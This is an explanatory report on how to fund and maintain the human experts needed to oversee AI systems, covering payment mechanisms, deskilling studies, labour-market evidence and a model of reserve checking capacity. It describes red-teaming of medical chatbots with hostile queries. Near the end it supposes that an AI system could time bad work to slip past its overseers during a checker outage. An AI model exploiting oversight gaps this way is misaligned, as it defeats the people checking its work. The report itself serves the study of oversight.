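# Funding mechanisms to sustain the human experts that AI oversight needs

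## What AI oversight asks of human experts, and the ways to pay for them

AI oversight is the checking and correcting of what AI systems do. Much of it needs domain experts, people with training and practice in a field such as medicine, law or virology. Someone without that skill can read a fluent answer about a drug dose without noticing that the dose is ten times too high. AI developers, governments and independent assessors can pay for expert help through hourly pay, grants, prizes, contracts and several less familiar funding mechanisms.

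The funding method matters because AI systems are taking over some of the everyday work through which doctors, lawyers and programmers build and maintain their skills. A payment can fund this year's checking without supporting the people who would have to do it ten years from now.

### One physician, three jobs

Experts do three kinds of oversight work. Feedback is expert judgement that a developer uses to train a model. Evaluation measures what a model can do, or how well it did a task, against a stated standard. Red-teaming is a search for harmful or wrong behaviour, so the developer can fix it. One physician can do all three with the same case.

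Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, tells a chatbot that she has taken ibuprofen all week for a sore back and that her stools have turned black. A physician writes a model answer, which says that this may be bleeding in the gut and that she should go to an emergency department now and take no more ibuprofen. The physician then turns the answer into a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model can use to grade any reply. A reply might earn ten points for sending the patient to emergency care and five for naming the drug combination, and lose ten for advising her to wait a few days.

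*MedRealMM* (2026), a test built on consultations from the Chinese platform JD Health, uses rubrics because many different replies could be good. A language model drafts each rubric from a physician's original reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked dangers, in repeated rounds, until they have nothing to add. The original reply is only a starting point for the criteria, so a model's answer need not resemble it.

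If the developer trains the model on the resulting grades, the physician has given feedback. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared model-drafted rubrics with the same rubrics after physicians had revised them, using each set to train a model. The model trained with the physicians' revisions did better on six of seven scores, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and worse on the seventh. Rubrics generated from a stock of general health principles beat the physicians' revisions on two of the scores and trailed on five. This is some evidence that a developer can reuse expert judgement once it has bought it, which would benefit the developer but make it harder for experts to earn a living from the work.

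If the developer holds the case back as a test, the same rubric can be used for evaluation, but grading by hand soon becomes impractical. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, so marking eleven models in full takes 825,000 separate decisions, and models do most of the marking. On a held-out sample, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as satisfied, while two groups of experts marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Four of the top five models stayed in the top five when the grader changed, so the model grader was much more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good each one was.

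In red-teaming, the physician tries to make the model fail. The physician now mentions the black stools only in passing, or poses as a pharmacist and asks for the dose of a stronger painkiller. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) includes about 10,000 hostile queries like these, among them requests for prescriptions that the system has no authority to give and attempts to get it to play a role. According to *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), earlier stress tests supervised by clinicians found critical errors that standard testing had missed.

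*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for paying physicians at all. OpenAI's best system outscored physicians who answered cases in their own specialty with web access and no time limit. About a third of the cases were deliberate attacks. But three or more physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each case, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, argues in VentureBeat that a rubric captures only what its writer knew to measure. Someone still has to notice dangers that no criterion covers, though it is an open question how often a doctor who would have written a worse answer than the system can do that.

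### Stock and flow, availability and competence

The stock of experts is everyone alive today who has the skill, and the flow is the newcomers who join each year. A buyer can hire from the stock within weeks, but the flow depends on decisions that students and employers made years earlier, so a decline in the flow can go unnoticed for a long time.

Oversight work already draws on doctors who are still in training. For *SafeMed-R1*, 160 paid physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months. Of these, 10% were chief medical officers, 43% were residents (junior hospital doctors) in their third year or later, and 47% were residents in their first or second year. If a hospital system took on fewer residents, this pool of reviewers would shrink almost at once.

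An expert may also be willing to take the work at the fee and on the dates offered but no longer be able to do it. Raising the fee makes more physicians available fairly quickly, but their competence depends on what they do during the rest of the week. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article of July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and at some point loses the feel for a strategic omission. The lawyer's licence and hourly rate would stay the same throughout. The article argues for regular practice without the system, as pilots fly without the autopilot. It presents no measurements of its own, but researchers have looked for this loss of skill directly in several fields, including colonoscopy.

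### Why a market may supply too few experts

A developer who hires a physician by the hour pays only for the physician's time. Taxpayers, insurers, hospitals and the physician paid for the training that makes the hour valuable, including medical school, supervised years in hospital and experience with thousands of patients. They paid because they expected a medical career to follow. As long as that career exists, AI developers can hire from it cheaply. If AI shrinks the career, the hourly fee has to cover the full cost of the training, and no single buyer has a reason to offer that much. Al-Dahle describes the same problem in office work, where companies automated the entry-level jobs first. Each decision made sense for the company that made it, but together they removed the jobs that had been training the next generation of evaluators.

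If experts become scarce, their fees may rise and attract more students. But a student choosing medicine today has to guess what AI developers will pay in ten or fifteen years, and developers cannot easily make promises that far ahead. If a company pays for the training itself, the trainee may leave for a competitor.

Another problem is that oversight work benefits people who don't pay for it. When a red-teamer finds that a popular model gives lethal dosing advice, patients are safer, and rival developers can look for the same fault for free. Economists describe the same problem in research. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, restate Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that an invention is information, which is costly for the inventor to produce and nearly free for a rival to copy, so an inventor without protection may not produce it. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026),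 in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, add that the problem is worse when the benefits spill over to third parties, as they do with vaccines.

The parallel is imperfect because a developer has good commercial reasons to buy feedback, since it can keep a rubric secret and benefit from a better product. The argument is strongest for work whose results help outsiders or embarrass the developer, which includes much red-teaming and independent evaluation.

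### Push funding, pull funding and the mechanisms

Push funding pays for effort or other inputs before anyone knows the result, while pull funding pays only once there is a result. The table shows how the main mechanisms would apply to the physician.

| Mechanism | What the funder promises | What it could mean for the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly purchase | A price per hour or per task | She grades forty answers and sends an invoice |
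| Grant | Money in advance for a described project | A funded year to study how chatbots miss drug interactions |
| Procurement contract | Payment to a chosen supplier for specified work | Her hospital tests a model for a government agency |
| Prize | A sum for whoever delivers a stated result | She wins it if her question defeats every leading model |
| Advance market commitment | A binding promise, made before the supply exists, to buy a product that meets a set standard or to top up its price | A government undertakes to buy reviews from any new panel that passes a test of error-spotting |
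| Availability payment | A fixed fee for being ready, whatever the amount of service used | A retainer keeps her on call and in practice |
| Levy | Nothing by itself: it is a compulsory charge that raises the money | Developers pay into a fund, which then hires her by one of the other routes |

Grants are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding. Buying a physician's time by the hour is close to push funding, because the physician is paid whether or not they find anything. A procurement contract can be either, depending on whether it pays for the work or for the delivered result.

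Pull funding lets the government set a goal without deciding who is best placed to reach it or how, and pay only on success, as The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, explains in the case of prizes. But someone has to define success. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is good enough for a grant, with the more specific target that pull funding needs, such as a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. If the target is vague, such as "make medical chatbots safer", the funder can claim that the work fell short and keep the money, and a court would struggle to say otherwise. People who expect this put in less effort, which economists call the hold-up problem.

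Pull funding also works only if suppliers can increase output in response. Clancy and colleagues cite a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol, a mature product, met its targets through 2022, but ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances and fell far short. A promise to buy expert reviews would presumably attract existing physicians much faster than it would produce new ones.

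*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) models when a funder should prefer grants and when it should prefer prizes. A project's chance of success is θ × y × ρ(x), where θ is the project's promise, which only the researcher knows, y is her effort, which the funder cannot observe, and ρ(x) rises with the investment x, which the funder can observe. If only effort were hidden, the best scheme would be a prize equal to the full value of success to the funder, with an entry fee to recover the surplus. If only promise were hidden, a pure grant would be best. Prizes would overpay a researcher who passed off a strong project as a weak one, because she would win more often than someone whose project really was weak, whereas a grant is worth the same to both. When both are hidden, the most promising projects always get a prize and weaker ones may get only a grant. The grant still encourages effort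 indirectly, because better equipment makes effort more productive.

### Wright's comparison of patents, prizes and contracts

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer credit its author, the economist Brian Wright, with the first formal treatment of how unequal information should guide the choice among them. The best mechanism depends on who knows what the work will cost and what it will be worth.

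Gallini and Scotchmer's own comparison, which they describe as much in Wright's spirit, starts with the case where everyone knows a project's costs and value. A government should then pick the projects with the largest net benefit and pay on delivery out of general taxation. It doesn't need patents, which reward the inventor through a monopoly price and so exclude some users who would have paid what the product costs to make. Patents become useful when only firms know the costs and the value, because a firm that backs a bad project loses its own money. If the sponsor knows the value, a prize can give firms as strong an incentive as a patent without the monopoly price. If the sponsor knows the value but not which supplier is cheapest, it can award a procurement contract through negotiation or an auction.

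Davis and Davis (2004) retell one of Wright's examples in *How Effective Are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*. In 1795, a French society offered 12,000 francs for a way of preserving food that the army could use. The society knew what it wanted but did not know who could supply it. Nicolas Appert collected the prize in 1810 for inventing canning.

*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) explains why a sponsor cannot simply reimburse whatever the work costs. Accounts show what a researcher spent, which may include personal travel claimed as a conference, but not what the result needed. A sponsor that rewards only successes must also cover the cost of failures. If one attempt in five succeeds, each reward has to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

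Maurer and Scotchmer also point out that models like Wright's assume everyone knows how spending turns into knowledge, and so leave out the possibility that good ideas are scarce. This is a serious omission for red-teaming, where ideas for attacks are often scarce. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, come closer to the buyer's position by distinguishing buyers who know both their needs and the technology, only their needs, or neither. They favour prizes when the buyer can specify the need but not the solution, and they want the buyer to carry more of the risk through upfront payments as the work gets riskier.

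For oversight, this suggests paying experts by contract or by the hour to grade against a finished rubric, offering prizes for attacks nobody has thought of, and giving grants where even the question is unclear. Patents are mostly unsuitable, because an exclusive right to sell a safety warning would defeat the warning's purpose.

### Four questions to put to every payment

Wright's comparison covers the delivery of a single piece of work. A sponsor could solve the information problem, receive an excellent evaluation, and still have no experts practicing afterwards. An assessment of each mechanism therefore also needs to consider how it affects the experts.

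1. **Does the money pay for practice?** Grading chatbot answers exercises a physician's judgement of text. It may do little for her ability to examine a patient and reach a diagnosis before a machine has offered one.
2. **Does it train newcomers?** A buyer in a hurry wants people who are already good. Even grants lean this way: Gallini and Scotchmer note that funders keep grant-holders honest by tying future money to past success, and a beginner has no past success.
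3. **Does it last when demand falls?** A developer may stop needing cardiologists the month its model passes the cardiology tests. The cardiologists will find other things to do, and may be out of practice when the next model fails in some new way.
4. **Does it leave the expert free to report bad news?** A red-teamer whose next contract depends on the developer has a reason to go easy. Prizes for finding failures reverse the incentive, and may tempt her to call a trivial fault a dangerous one.

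## Colonoscopy, freelance work and first jobs: evidence that AI weakens skills and expert markets

The case for special payments to experts depends on the premise that AI is reducing the practice, pay or recruitment that produces them. If that is wrong, developers can keep hiring physicians by the hour without paying to sustain the profession. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by measuring how people who are used to AI perform without it, tracking contracts on a freelance marketplace, and following young workers through payroll records. The evidence of damage is fairly good for freelance writing and translation but surprisingly thin for medicine.

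### Four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. In many randomised trials, AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen have raised the detection rate.

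Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres adopted an AI system in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial in which the date determined whether a patient's procedure had AI help. The researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before adoption with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the system. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had 27.6 years of experience.

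The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to a prompt become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI helped them.

The study doesn't show that AI caused the fall, though, because it has no AI-free centres for estimating what the same doctors would have found in early 2022 without AI. The trial's randomisation between assisted and unassisted procedures doesn't help, because doctors who were now used to AI performed both.

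Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, against 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The doctors may also have been in more of a hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking while withdrawing the camera. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, points to this missing withdrawal time and to likely remaining differences between the two groups of patients. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been assigned to the unassisted group at random.

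With AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had got worse. But rates would also have fallen both with and without AI if the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas. The drop in the assisted group was not statistically significant after adjustment. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure did not change.

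### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, also worked on a trial with a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

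The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the rates in the first and last phases were practically the same. The six experienced doctors' rate barely changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%. Three of them ended with a lower rate than they started with, and three ended with a higher one.

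The two studies tested different situations. In Poland, the doctors used AI on some days and not on others. In Norway, the clinics removed the AI, and the doctors then did about a hundred procedures each, though some did far fewer. Both results could be right, because a doctor who has only stopped looking hard could recover within a few weeks. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation.

For AI oversight, the Polish situation may be more relevant, since people who take over from a failed automated checker have to find errors from the first day. But if the loss were temporary, a few weeks of supervised practice would be a much cheaper remedy than training new experts.

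The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill, either. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean that the detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached their last phase an average of almost two years after joining the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

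### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on people learning a new skill, whereas the colonoscopy studies concern people who already had the skill. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library that lets a Python program do several things at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

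The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference the paper reports as 17%. That group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot. The biggest gap was in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), the part of the quiz closest to oversight. A plausible reason is that people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them.

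Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they worked.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
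| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked the chatbot only about concepts learned much more than those who handed everything over to it, and needed only two and a half minutes longer, which is encouraging for anyone designing training. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may be partly because curious people both ask better questions and do better in quizzes.

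The session lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work. It also provides little evidence about people learning a profession, because the participants were beginners only with this library. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior.

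In the first trial run, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin got participants to comply only after moving to another platform where they could record participants' screens. A funder that pays programmers to practice without AI might need similar monitoring.

### Fewer contracts, and cheaper winners

Skill can also disappear because nobody pays people to use it. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and the 2,259,060 contracts they won between January 2021 and March 2026. They scored each line of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. They then compared how demand changed in higher-scoring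 and lower-scoring lines of work after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Demand in the most exposed category, translation, fell by about 7% relative to a category with no exposure. The gap was still widening in the last year of the data, when it was 9.6%. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to exposure, so demand for accountants, who have a quarter of translators' exposure, would have fallen by a little under 2%.

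For the supply of experts, it matters more whether clients still care about expertise. Siddiq and Zhang divided the information on a freelancer's profile into four groups, which were self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and price. For every quarter, they fitted a model to each of the 16 possible combinations of these groups and measured how well it predicted who won contracts. The importance of credentials, for example, is the average change in a freelancer's predicted demand when credentials are added to the other information. In the most exposed work, the combined importance of everything except price fell by 7.8%, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%.

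Much of this result comes from arithmetic rather than from a change in how much credentials matter. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls, their total must fall too. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the changes were −0.0285 for self-description, −0.0238 for credentials, −0.0294 for reputation and +0.0111 for price. They add up to −0.0706, almost the same as the change in demand, −0.0725. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the rise in price.

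A further difficulty is that a profile also reveals a person's trade. If clients just ordered fewer translations, the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts, and the method could record a loss of importance even if clients still chose the best-qualified translator every time.

Two follow-up tests are therefore more convincing. Freelancers with strong profiles used to win more work than others, and this advantage shrank more in exposed categories. Clients in those categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers, who were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the business school's magazine. Expensive freelancers saw no such rise. This could be because clients think AI has made freelancers more or less interchangeable, or because the jobs on offer had become simpler. Siddiq and Zhang say they can't fully separate the two explanations.

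The data exclude people who closed their Upwork accounts before March 2026, so the study may understate the damage. Its coverage of the professions is also limited. Upwork has categories for legal work, accounting and engineering but none for medicine, and the doctors and lawyers who train AI systems mostly find that work elsewhere, in a market with its own rates. The study can support a worry about incentives, because students who see clients giving less weight to qualifications have less reason to spend years earning them.

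### Upwork's more hopeful numbers

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, describes a market that is changing more than shrinking. Job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Video and animation, which people less often try to do with ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted the pattern that work people do heavily with ChatGPT loses share and other work gains it.

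Some of the recent gains in share of posts were in expert work and in checking. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the share of all posts rose by 0.58 percentage points for software testing, 0.49 for corporate and contract law, and 0.41 for international and immigration law. It fell by 0.16 points for accounting and bookkeeping. A category's share can rise even if its number of posts falls.

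The report also cites earlier Upwork research that found growing demand for complex services in which people supervise, review and correct what AI produces, while simple tasks done with AI became more common but paid less. Upwork's clients appear to want people involved. In Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, 66% of clients express high trust in work by freelancers who use AI, against 26% for work by AI alone. Upwork has an interest in this conclusion because it earns money from human freelancers.

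AI-related posts offer fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Chin and colleagues count a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output, so the 52% is not a measure of what clients pay for checking AI. The largest group of tasks is building chatbots and machine-learning models, and such projects may pay more because they are bigger. The budgets are also what clients say they will pay, which may differ from what freelancers receive.

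*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers who correct AI output. They report that clients now generate a first draft with AI and hire someone to repair it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators experienced this earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to fix machine translations. Rajpal points out that this can be harder than translating from scratch, because errors are hard to notice in fluent sentences. Writers who spend the day correcting AI drafts also get less practice in writing. This is a position paper, and the interviews can't establish how common the experience is. But the freelancers' reports are compatible with Upwork's figures, because demand for review can rise while pay per piece falls.

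### Young workers in exposed occupations

Beginners have no reputation and little experience, so they depend on employers who will pay them while they learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs that AI was reducing these opportunities, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Pay changed little.

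*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of how firms replace labour with AI, reviews this kind of evidence and describes a change in who gets hired, by age, skill and exposure to AI, rather than a general loss of jobs. This is awkward for the supply of experts, because the number of existing experts is healthy but fewer new ones are entering.

The strongest rival explanations point to other changes around 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Interest rates rose sharply, which hurts firms that depend on investors' money. A change in US tax law made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Young people also suffer first in almost any downturn, because companies stop hiring before they lay off staff.

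Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen address some of this by controlling for whatever was happening at each firm in each period. If a company was in trouble, its less exposed young workers should have suffered too. They also found the same pattern after leaving out technology firms. But the first check would not rule out a shock that hit programmers in particular, and the second might not either, because banks and retailers also employ programmers. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since most firms were using little AI in early 2023. AI probably explains part of the decline, but it is hard to say how much.

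The result is even harder to extend to medicine. The number of doctors in training depends mainly on how many posts hospitals and governments pay for, so young doctors could be safe from the pressure that young programmers face. Paying for these posts is already a funding mechanism of a sort, and most other professions have nothing like it.

### When automation raises the value of expertise

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer an explanation of why automation helps some experts and harms others. A job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If a machine takes over the harder tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while pay falls.

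Their example of the first case is the accounting clerk. Computers took over much of the routine calculation and record-keeping, which were among the easier parts of the job, and clerks were left with problems that needed judgement, such as working out why two sets of accounts disagree. So pay rose and employment fell. Their example of the second is the inventory clerk. Record-keeping was among the more skilled parts of that job, and once computers did it, clerks were left with more of the physical handling of stock, so pay fell and employment rose.

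Freelance translation resembles the inventory clerk's case, at least from the client's point of view, because the machine does the translating and only tidying up remains. If Rajpal is right that the tidying up takes real skill, the theory needs a qualification, since pay depends on how difficult clients think the remaining work is. Clients who can't recognise a bad translation may be slow to discover that they have underestimated the work. A physician who checks AI answers could be undervalued in the same way by a hospital that can't tell a careful check from a careless one.

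The accounting clerk's case is good news for experts who are already qualified, but the easier tasks are often the ones that beginners do. A law firm that automates document review may pay its senior lawyers more and still have nobody to replace them in 2040. This would produce the pattern in the payroll data, with experienced workers doing well in the same occupations where young ones can't get started. High fees for experts are therefore weak evidence that their supply is secure.

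### Where erosion has shown up, and where nobody has looked

Demand has fallen most clearly in freelance translation and writing. Entry-level software work has also shrunk, though the reasons are disputed. Upwork's figures for legal work and software testing, and payroll data on experienced workers, are evidence against a general decline.

Evidence on skill covers a much narrower range of work. There are two colonoscopy studies, which disagree, and one short programming experiment, with some support from aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Regulators already require pilots to keep in practice. In another simulator study, pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than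 the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is worrying for AI oversight, which is almost entirely mental work.

Finding a polyp on a screen is also different from working out what is wrong with a patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites only the Polish study as evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review, doctors scored about the same with access to GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial measured how well doctors reason with AI available, but not how they would reason after relying on it for a year.

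Nobody seems to have run the Polish or Norwegian test on lawyers reviewing contracts or virologists judging whether an answer is dangerous. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether a year of grading AI answers for a living makes experts better or worse at catching mistakes on their own. An AI developer could find out fairly cheaply by having its graders work through one set of cases unaided when they start and another a year later.

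## How large a reserve of practised checkers must be, and why organisations keep too few

Suppose a developer tested its graders without AI and found that they caught half of the errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast their skill is fading and how soon anyone else could be ready to help. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, have used these quantities to build a model of verification capacity, which is people's measured ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. A reserve is verification capacity that exists before anyone needs it. The model shows how to calculate the reserve needed, and why a sensibly run organisation may hold much less.

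### Scoring people with planted errors

A hospital could test a physician by taking 200 verified AI-written answers, planting a dangerous error in 100 of them, and having her mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Her hit rate is the share of planted errors she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers she flags. The hospital needs both rates, because a physician who flagged every answer would have a perfect hit rate.

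The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A physician who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers has a d′ of 1.645. If she becomes more suspicious but no more skilful, both rates rise and d′ stays the same. If she wrongly flagged 20% of the sound answers, she would catch 78.9% of the errors.

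The theory behind the index assumes that each answer gives the physician a noisy impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty answers look worse on average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the noise. An automated checker also has a noisy impression. If its noise is unrelated to hers, combining the two impressions cancels some of it, as averaging the readings of two thermometers does. Precision, defined as one divided by the variance of the noise, adds across the two sources. Since d′ is proportional to the square root of precision, d′ squared adds too. If a person and a checker each have a d′ of 1, their joint d′ is √2, or 1.41. At a 5% false-alarm rate, each would catch 26% of errors alone, and together they would catch 41%.

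The hospital can then find out whether physicians are using the checker well by scoring the physician alone, the checker alone, and the two together. If the squared d′ for the two together is less than the sum of their separate squared d′ values, either they make the same mistakes or the physician is deferring to the checker when she knows better. Retesting the checker on recent cases can also reveal that it has become less accurate, perhaps because the cases have changed.

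*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts with planted errors as they checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations plant errors to find out whether their reviewers are just approving everything.

The method needs many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d′ squared has a standard error of about 0.8 at the skill level of the physician above. That is precise enough to distinguish her d′ squared of 2.71 from the 8.56 needed to catch 90% of errors, but far too imprecise to detect the loss of 0.37 that Gan and Gan assume she would have after one period without practice. To measure how fast skill fades, a funder would have to wait longer between tests or pool the results of many people. The test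 also covers only the types of error that someone thought to plant.

### A simulation in which the best checker leaves the weakest reserve

Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. Each period, an organisation decides how much routine work to leave for people to practise on and how much separate training to buy. People lose 15% of their capability per period unless they replace it. The automated checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. Each organisation pays for all the harm from the errors it misses, and minimises the sum of that harm and the cost of keeping people skilled.

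The table shows what happens, at a 5% false-alarm rate, when an outage follows a long period of normal working. Capability is the amount by which people's d′ squared exceeds 0.25, the value for someone without specialist training. All figures are simulated, with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration.

| Automated checker | Its own d′ squared | Human capability kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught as an outage starts | Errors caught ten periods later |
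|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does better than the others on every ordinary day and much worse on the first day of an outage. This is because evidence has diminishing returns. A first unit of human capability raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best, which is hardly worth paying for. So this organisation stops leaving any routine work for people and buys only a little cheap training.

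In the simulation, averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The first organisation's choice therefore makes sense if errors arrive at random. It makes much less sense if someone can choose when they occur. An attacker, or an AI system trying to get bad work past its overseers, could wait for the start of an outage, when 78.5% of errors get through.

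The result depends on human skill substituting for the checker. Some tools have the opposite effect, because they produce evidence that only an expert can interpret. Even within the model, skill and checking can reinforce each other if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3%) and the checker is weak. No one has shown that this mechanism operates in a real organisation. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest, but it can't show why unaided detection fell. Gan and Gan propose a better test, which would give teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly test them without it.

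### The stock to hold before an outage

If an organisation starts training people only after the checker fails, decisions made before the training takes effect still need checking, and the existing staff lose skill in the meantime.

Let K be the capability at the start of an outage, q the share that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training takes effect. After j periods without new training, q^j × K is left. The last decision that the existing staff must cover alone comes L − 1 periods after the start. If the job requires a capability of K*, then q^(L−1) × K must be at least K*, and so

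K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

Suppose an organisation requires a reserve of 1, training takes four periods, and 90% of skill survives each period. If it starts with 1, it has 0.9 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth, so it falls short from the second decision. To still have 1 at the fourth, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. With a ten-period lag, which might be realistic for medical specialists if a period is a year, it would need to start with about 2.6.

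Trainees already on their way reduce the reserve needed. If newcomers add 0.1 in every period, they exactly replace what the others lose, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. A profession with a steady intake therefore needs a much smaller reserve than one that has stopped recruiting. The length of each outage also matters. Frequent one-period failures may make a checker unavailable for as much time in total as a rare failure that lasts a year, but only the long failure gives skill time to fade.

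The capability an organisation needs depends on its detection target. Catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker has. With the four-period lag and 90% survival, that organisation would have to start with 11.4.

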